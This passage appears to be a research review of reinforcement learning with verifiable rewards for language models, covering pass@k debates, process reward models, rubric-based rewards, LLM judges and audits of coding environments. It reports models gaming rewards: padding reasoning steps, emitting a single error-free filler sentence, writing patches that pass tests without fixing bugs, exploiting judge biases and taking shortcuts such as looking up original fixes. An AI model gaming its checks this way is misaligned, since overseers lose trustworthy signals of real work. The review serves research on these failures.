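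RLVR would be hopeless for a model that started by writing random text. Choosing at random from 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ tries on average. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text, makes sensible answers likely before any reward arrives. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths contest. Before any RLVR, the model solved 7.4% of them on the first try and 53.3% within 256 tries.

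*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied RLVR to snapshots from different stages of pretraining. Early snapshots barely improved, even with correct rewards, but later ones improved. Training on examples before RLVR can also help. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four operations in a row to a piece of text, such as rotating it or changing its case. With RLVR alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Models that first trained on examples of combined operations started RLVR at about 40% and reached about 50%, using half as many tokens in total.

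### Does RLVR teach new abilities?

If correct answers are already within reach after pretraining, RLVR may only make the model produce them more often. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per try, its expected value is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is a rough measure of what the model can do at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. In this invented example, a model improves on an easier problem and almost loses a harder one:

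| | Easier problem, per try | Harder problem, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models (the same models before RLVR) on the first try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its trained version. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast,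 raised pass@k at every k.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts lucky guesses. It finds that RLVR helps at every k when only answers with correct reasoning count. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. They left out one unclear case and found that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six. The pattern also held for programming problems, where guesses rarely pass all the tests.

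Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. Similarly, in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Overtraining may cause much of the loss. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that models are most likely to lose the problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

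Some of this exchange is probably due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so the problem can count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next without any change in the model. Artificial tasks give clearer evidence because researchers can control what the model knew beforehand.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues took a model that already knew a set of operations on text and trained it with RLVR to combine them. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than those in training, and the skill carried over to a different task. They also found that practising single operations with RLVR didn't teach the model to combine them. This may explain why the models in *OMEGA* (2025), which practised two maths skills separately, usually failed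 on problems that needed both.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge. They taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or using either method at random, and then ran RLVR on longer puzzles. The forwards-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only models at about 50%. Models taught both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which puzzle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count chaining more steps together as improving an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as new.

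In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in a programming language of their own, based on a factory game. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Training with ordinary GRPO made no progress. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress soon levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then continued training the partly trained model with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the model suddenly found the key strategy, and by the end of training it could solve every test puzzle within 128 tries.

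The effect of RLVR also depends on what the model was trained on beforehand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RLVR on pretraining snapshots raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the snapshots had first been trained on solutions to the same questions, RLVR mostly raised pass@1.

Ordinary RLVR therefore seems mainly to make existing solutions more reliable, while making rare ones somewhat less likely. It can also teach a model to combine familiar steps into new procedures if the training problems require those procedures and some attempts are rewarded. These experiments mostly used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and they don't show what longer training of larger models can do.

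### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Sun and colleagues could give partial credit because a program can pass some of its tests. A half-finished calculation has no tests, so researchers train a *process reward model* to score each step of the reasoning. People can label the steps as right or wrong, or a language model can finish the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the step gets a label of 0.75. The process reward model learns to predict these labels from the text. Either kind of label can be wrong. A model may reach the correct answer by luck after a bad step, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements, are faulty.

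Step scores are a form of shaping reward, and adding them up has the same flaw as the corridor robot's loitering bonus. If every sound step scores 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, but a model that restates its result in ten more steps earns 13.5. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models did learn to repeat unnecessary steps. It proposes two repairs, called Clip and Delta, while *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the lowest score:

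| Method | Reward | Effect of ten extra steps that score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All step scores added up | Rises from 4.5 to 13.5 |
| Clip | Zero for steps above a threshold, negative for those below | None, if the threshold is 0.9 or lower |
| Delta | Differences between neighbouring scores, which cancel when added | None |
| Minimum | The lowest step score | None |

With the minimum, models matched the results of training on verified answers in 30% of the steps. They did better when training also included a few verified answers.

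*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses potential-based shaping, with a model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished answer. The usual fix for episodes that end is to set the final potential to zero, but then every answer to the same question would get the same total shaping reward. This would have no effect in GRPO, which uses only the differences between answers' total rewards. Shaping that is guaranteed not to change the optimal policy can therefore help only algorithms that give credit to individual steps.

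If the designer keeps the final score and it stays between 0 and 1, a correct answer can never earn less than a wrong one, and the score only determines which correct answer earns the most. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the score alone determines which one the model learns to imitate.

Using a process reward model's scores as the reward is risky because these models are easy to fool. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems with only those scores as the reward. When Skywork was the process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. Rephrasing the trained model's answers to new problems, without changing the maths, cut their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The model's answers averaged 0.246 before training, so style accounted for 43% of the gain.

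The second scorer, from the Qwen family, checks for errors, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the reward. The model soon wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so it earned the full reward, while accuracy fell to zero. Using the lowest score prevents padding, but it also rewards a model for avoiding any claim that could be wrong.

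The researchers had already tested the scorers by searching for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same attack failed against the Qwen scorer. Resisting that attack didn't protect the Qwen scorer during training. The training test was severe because the problems were far too hard for the model being trained, which earned nothing extra for a correct answer.

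### Entropy collapse and exploration bonuses

Language models may need an exploration bonus because RLVR tends to reduce variety. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability p over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. It usually falls during RLVR because correct answers that are already common appear in more groups, so training reinforces them more often and makes them even more common. A correct method that the model rarely uses is missing from most groups, so training rarely reinforces it.

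Low entropy explains only part of the decline in pass@k. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's answers until their entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better than before at some values of k, but the base model still did better overall.

The simplest bonus adds βH to the reward, where H is the model's entropy and β is a small weight. But a model can earn this bonus by splitting probability between "so" and "thus", which doesn't lead to a new solution. Random text has the highest entropy, so a bonus that is too large rewards randomness, as in the noisy-television problem. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that models with low entropy can settle on poor solutions, but recommends controlling entropy only to keep training stable, not as a substitute for informative rewards.

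Novelty bonuses have the same problem with long answers that visit counts had with Atari screens, because almost every one is new. The designer therefore has to count something broader than exact wording, such as final answers. Suppose the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of attempts with the same final answer. If seven of eight attempts end in 12 and one ends in 15, each 12 earns about 0.38 and the 15 earns 1. A curiosity bonus can instead reward answers to which the model gave a low probability. Nonsense also has a low probability, so this bonus needs a tight limit.

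A small β is not enough to impose that limit if the designer adds the bonus before GRPO computes the advantages. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and one gets a bonus of 0.01 while the other seven get none. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny here, so the answer with the bonus receives an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would receive. Adding a small bonus after GRPO computes the advantages avoids this problem.

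A model can also explore more without a bonus if training concentrates on problems that it fails. Chen and colleagues weight each problem by how much a higher success rate would be expected to raise pass@k. In their main experiments, their formula gives a weight of 6 to a problem with no successes in eight answers, 2.1 to one with a single success, and zero to any with four or more. They give wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so even a group of failures moves the model away from the mistakes it has tried. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

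| Benchmark | Measure | Base model | GRPO | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Pass@1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | Pass@256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

With many attempts per problem, the weighted method matched or beat the base model, but its first-try accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain in pass@256 means three more problems solved.

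In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model in three rounds. In each round, they find problems that the model rarely or never solves in 256 tries, train it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then run GRPO. Across five models and three maths benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the method includes a teacher's solutions.

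### Rewards without an answer key

Some methods compute the reward from the model's own answers, so they can use problems that nobody has solved. In *majority voting*, the model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. A *self-confidence* reward is higher when the model gives its answer a high probability. It therefore lowers entropy, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus does.

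These rewards can help at first because a capable model's most common or most confident answer is often correct. But they make the model more consistent whether or not it is right. Suppose it meets two kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Majority reward goes to | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | The correct answer | Near 100% |
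| B | 20% | 50% | The wrong answer | Near 0% |

If three in four problems are of kind A, average accuracy rises from 42.5% to about 75%, even though the model no longer solves problems of kind B, which it used to solve one time in five. Progress then stops, because all the model's answers to a question agree and earn the same reward. Practice on A might improve its reasoning on B, but the reward itself works against that improvement.

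Continued training can also lower accuracy while the reward keeps rising. A model that answers "0" to every question earns the highest possible reward, because its answers to each question always match. If training pushes the model towards answering this way, a designer without an answer key may not notice the fall in accuracy.

### Random rewards as a control

A model's score can rise even when the reward contains no useful information. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with several useless rewards, including random ones. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

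Researchers have proposed several explanations. Shao and colleagues' explanation, as Zhang summarises it, is a bias from *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so clipping does not restrict its rise. Random updates may therefore favour whatever the model already does most often, which could raise the score of a Qwen model that often reasons well. Side effects of the algorithm can also do harm. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* traces breakdowns in long training runs of a 30-billion-parameter model to credit given to the wrong tokens rather than to a faulty verifier.

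*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on useless rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve answers they memorised during pretraining. Formatting may also contribute. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, wherever it appeared, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Under stricter rules, a model can gain points just by learning where to put its answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards had little effect on early pretraining snapshots but sometimes led to high accuracy in later ones, which suggests that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has.

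All these explanations could be partly true. Anyone who reports a gain from majority voting, self-confidence or an exploration bonus should therefore also train the same model on random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones, so a 20-point gain from a new reward there would not show that the reward works. A convincing test would also include a model from another family and problems written after its pretraining ended.

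## Where does the reward come from when no program can check the answer?

Most of the training problems in the last two sections came with an answer key or a set of tests, but most useful work has neither. No simple program can decide whether medical advice is sound, a web page is well designed or a research finding is true. Someone has to write down what counts as success, much as the designers of the walking robot did.

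### What automatic checks miss

A check used in training has to run at scale, cover what the user wants and stay reliable while a model learns to exploit it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, argues that no existing check does all three. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model can judge much more, but the model in training can learn to exploit its judgments. Human experts judge well, but they can't grade enough answers for training. Long software projects are especially hard to check because the specification leaves most details open and nobody can write tests for those details in advance.

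Research is also hard for a program to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. A program can confirm that the code runs, but it can't easily check whether the comparison was fair or whether the system reported the best of many attempts.

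The person who asked for the work often knows whether it helped, but rarely says so. The Qwen team had a model label more than 500,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 3.5% of the engineers' messages expressed approval, 20% expressed disapproval, and the rest were neutral.

### The price of a training task

Developers therefore pay for large numbers of tasks, each with its own check. The tasks run in *environments*, which are often copies of real software. A task in a copy of Airbnb's website might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The builders of these environments include specialist start-ups, companies that used to sell human-labelled data, and the AI developers themselves.

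Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost about $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, but a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Suppliers' contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty $200 task can waste computing worth twelve times its price.

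The interviewees found it easier to hire experts than to check their work, but some projects check thoroughly. In *POSEIDON* (2026), which turns scientific code into training environments, three researchers, at least one of them from the relevant field, independently review each environment.

### How many tasks are faulty?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often software tests accept a wrong fix. Rajan gave a language model 49 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, along with the tests and the first 30 lines of each correct fix, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on more inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

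With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. One patch worked only for the exact file names in the test. The first version of this audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, which is probably the source of the 28.5% in the earlier discussion of verifiers. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that in three of the 14 tasks first counted, the attacker had only reproduced the correct fix.

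These attacks were harsher than ordinary training, since the attacker was told to cheat and could see part of the answer. Without seeing any of the answer, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32% of tasks. Some of the differences may also be harmless. The rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. Rajan also checked 873 successful attempts from the data behind an existing coding agent, and a model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. An agent in reinforcement learning probably falls between these two cases, because nobody tells it to cheat but the reward reinforces any cheat it finds.

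Tests can also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited the SWE-Gym training set and often found tests that required details missing from the instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how a coding benchmark was repaired, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) includes a small manual check of agent environments.

| Set of tasks | Fault | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
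| SWE-bench Verified | Accepts a wrong fix | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49, depending on the attacker |
| SWE-Gym | Rejects a valid fix | 1,091 of 2,265 (48%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Any defect that led to repair or removal | 480 of 731 (66%) |
| *ProbeAgent* environments | Wrong expected answer or unclear output format | 6 of 20 |

Repairs are hard to get right. On SWE-Gym, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. In one of Rajan's experiments, a model wrote new tests for eight faulty tasks and a model judge marked seven of them as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, or about half an hour per original task. Rajan then attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

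### How a rubric becomes a reward

When tests can't capture the goal, developers often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Training then works as follows:

1. A person or a model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight. Desirable features get positive weights and undesirable ones get negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each criterion holds for each answer.
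4. A program combines these decisions into a score between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO compares the scores within the group, as it does with test results.

If w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 when the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the score is

R = [Σ w × g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w|

An answer therefore also earns points for avoiding what the rubric penalises.

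Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan. A short answer recommends cool running water for 20 minutes, a loose covering of cling film, and a visit to the doctor if the burn is larger than the person's hand. A long answer mentions everything on the rubric but recommends only two minutes of cooling and wrongly tells the person to rub butter on the burn.

| Criterion | Weight | Points for short answer | Points for long answer |
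|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says how long to cool it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says to cover it loosely | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions pain relief | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends ice | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | 18/20 = 0.90 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

In a group containing only these two answers, GRPO gives the long one an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric gives credit for any cooling time, right or wrong, and doesn't mention butter. Adding a penalty of 5 for recommending butter would reverse the order, with 0.92 for the short answer and 0.80 for the long one. But that penalty wouldn't cover other bad advice, such as using toothpaste.

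### Judges that give credit too easily

A judge can also misapply a good rubric, for example by deciding that "keep an eye on it" tells the person when to see a doctor. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated this kind of failure from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. For each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

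At regular intervals, three stronger models from different companies graded the answers against the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Decisions that wrongly gave credit, before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
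| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

So the problem was much worse than the weak judge's error rate before training suggested. The judge wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or said something merely related. These three kinds of error were about equally common. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error, but about a seventh as many.

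On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it didn't reveal the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the model's own probabilities. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

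Some flaws in a judge are easier to discover than others. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

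Some checks are harder to exploit because they are based on what an answer does. When a judge for web design saw only code and screenshots, the Qwen team's models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that saw recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, avoided this problem and led to better pages.

### Rubrics that omit what matters

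Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from before and after training. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

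About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell slightly. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

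A stronger judge can't correct for a rubric that omits something important. Even a perfect judge would give the long answer about the burn full marks. In medicine, the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, but the remaining fall probably comes largely from what the rubrics left out.

This evidence comes from one run per setting, and models judged overall quality. The link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline is also only a correlation. To test whether the emphasis caused the decline, researchers would have to change the weights or add penalties and retrain. Giving the rubric's writer a model answer seems to help. Gupta and Joshi report a HealthBench score of 35.9 for training with such rubrics, compared with 32.0 without.

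### Rewards that change as the model learns

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep revising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, automate this for creative writing and roleplay. Their reward consists of several scoring components and rules for combining them. Every five training steps, a language model acts as the reward's designer:

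1. It reads recent answers and their scores and looks for a failure, such as a trick that earns high scores or a group of answers with nearly identical scores.
2. It proposes several small changes to the criteria, the way of scoring or the combination of scores.
3. The program applies the current reward and each proposed version to the same recent answers.
4. It adopts the version that best corrects the failure while preserving useful distinctions between other answers. If no version is better, it keeps the current reward.

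Changing the criteria may not be enough to stop a model from exploiting them. If a model invents statistics, for example, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower its average score, whereas a separate deduction can outweigh what it gains by inventing them.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged the scores from three outside judges:

| Reward | Writing | Roleplay |
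|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final EvoRS reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The evolving reward had only a small advantage in writing, but in roleplay it was the only reward that clearly improved on the original model. The last row is the best evidence that the timing matters, because the final reward worked much worse when the model trained on it from the beginning.

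The Qwen team took a similar approach to coding. Their monitor reads the record of each attempt and penalises shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. A model regularly reviews new attempts and adds any shortcuts it discovers to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, successes that used a known shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while other successes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the monitor also decides which successes used a shortcut, so any that it misses are counted among the other successes and inflate that figure.

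The same difficulty affects any judge that changes along with the model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) accept in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that fixed judges go out of date, but warn that a model and its judge can settle on shared errors if nothing outside the loop corrects them. In EvoRS, replaying old answers shows whether a revised reward fixes what the designer considers a failure, but not whether the designer was right. Li and colleagues used outside judges only to measure the results.

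Wang and colleagues recommend anchoring the process in human preferences or training the judge to be harder to fool. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests scoring the finished policy with judges not used in training. This would catch a policy that had learned to exploit only the quirks of its own judge, but would miss one that had learned to fool judges in general, as happened in the experiment with reasoning judges.

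### What works for software

Running the code provides an outside standard for software. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends basing the reward on compiling and testing the code wherever possible, using other signals only in support. One method it describes, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the program passes its tests, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for broken code.

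For some software tasks, no program can reliably check the answer. An unfinished line of code often can't run, so researchers reward its similarity to the original or the usefulness of the material the model retrieved. For written descriptions of code, they usually reward overlap with a reference text, which measures shared wording better than shared meaning. Security flaws often have no reliable test either, so models learn from human labels.

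These recommendations summarise common practice rather than a controlled comparison of rewards. Even the best-supported one depends on the quality of the tests, which is in doubt given the audits of coding tasks.

### Cheaper to write, still expensive to check

Eureka showed that language models make reward code for robots much easier to write. *EvoNav* (2026) applies the same approach to robot navigation, and *R²E* (2026) gives a model several roles in a search for better rewards for robot hands and other simulated machines. Drafting a rubric or looking for a gap in a test is also cheap. Rajan's execution checks on the 49 SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model usage fees.

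Deciding what counts as success has not become easy in the same way. EvoNav still starts from measures of success, constraints and a simple reward adapted from an earlier system. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that writing good tasks depends more on knowledge of the subject and skill with prompts than on expertise in machine learning. A general assistant needs thousands of such tasks, which is the problem Mathewson raised about writing rewards by hand.

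Robotics is starting to face the problems of learned judges too. *No Free Checker* notes that researchers have hardly studied how long a robot can train against a learned judge before the judge's scores stop reflecting performance on the task.
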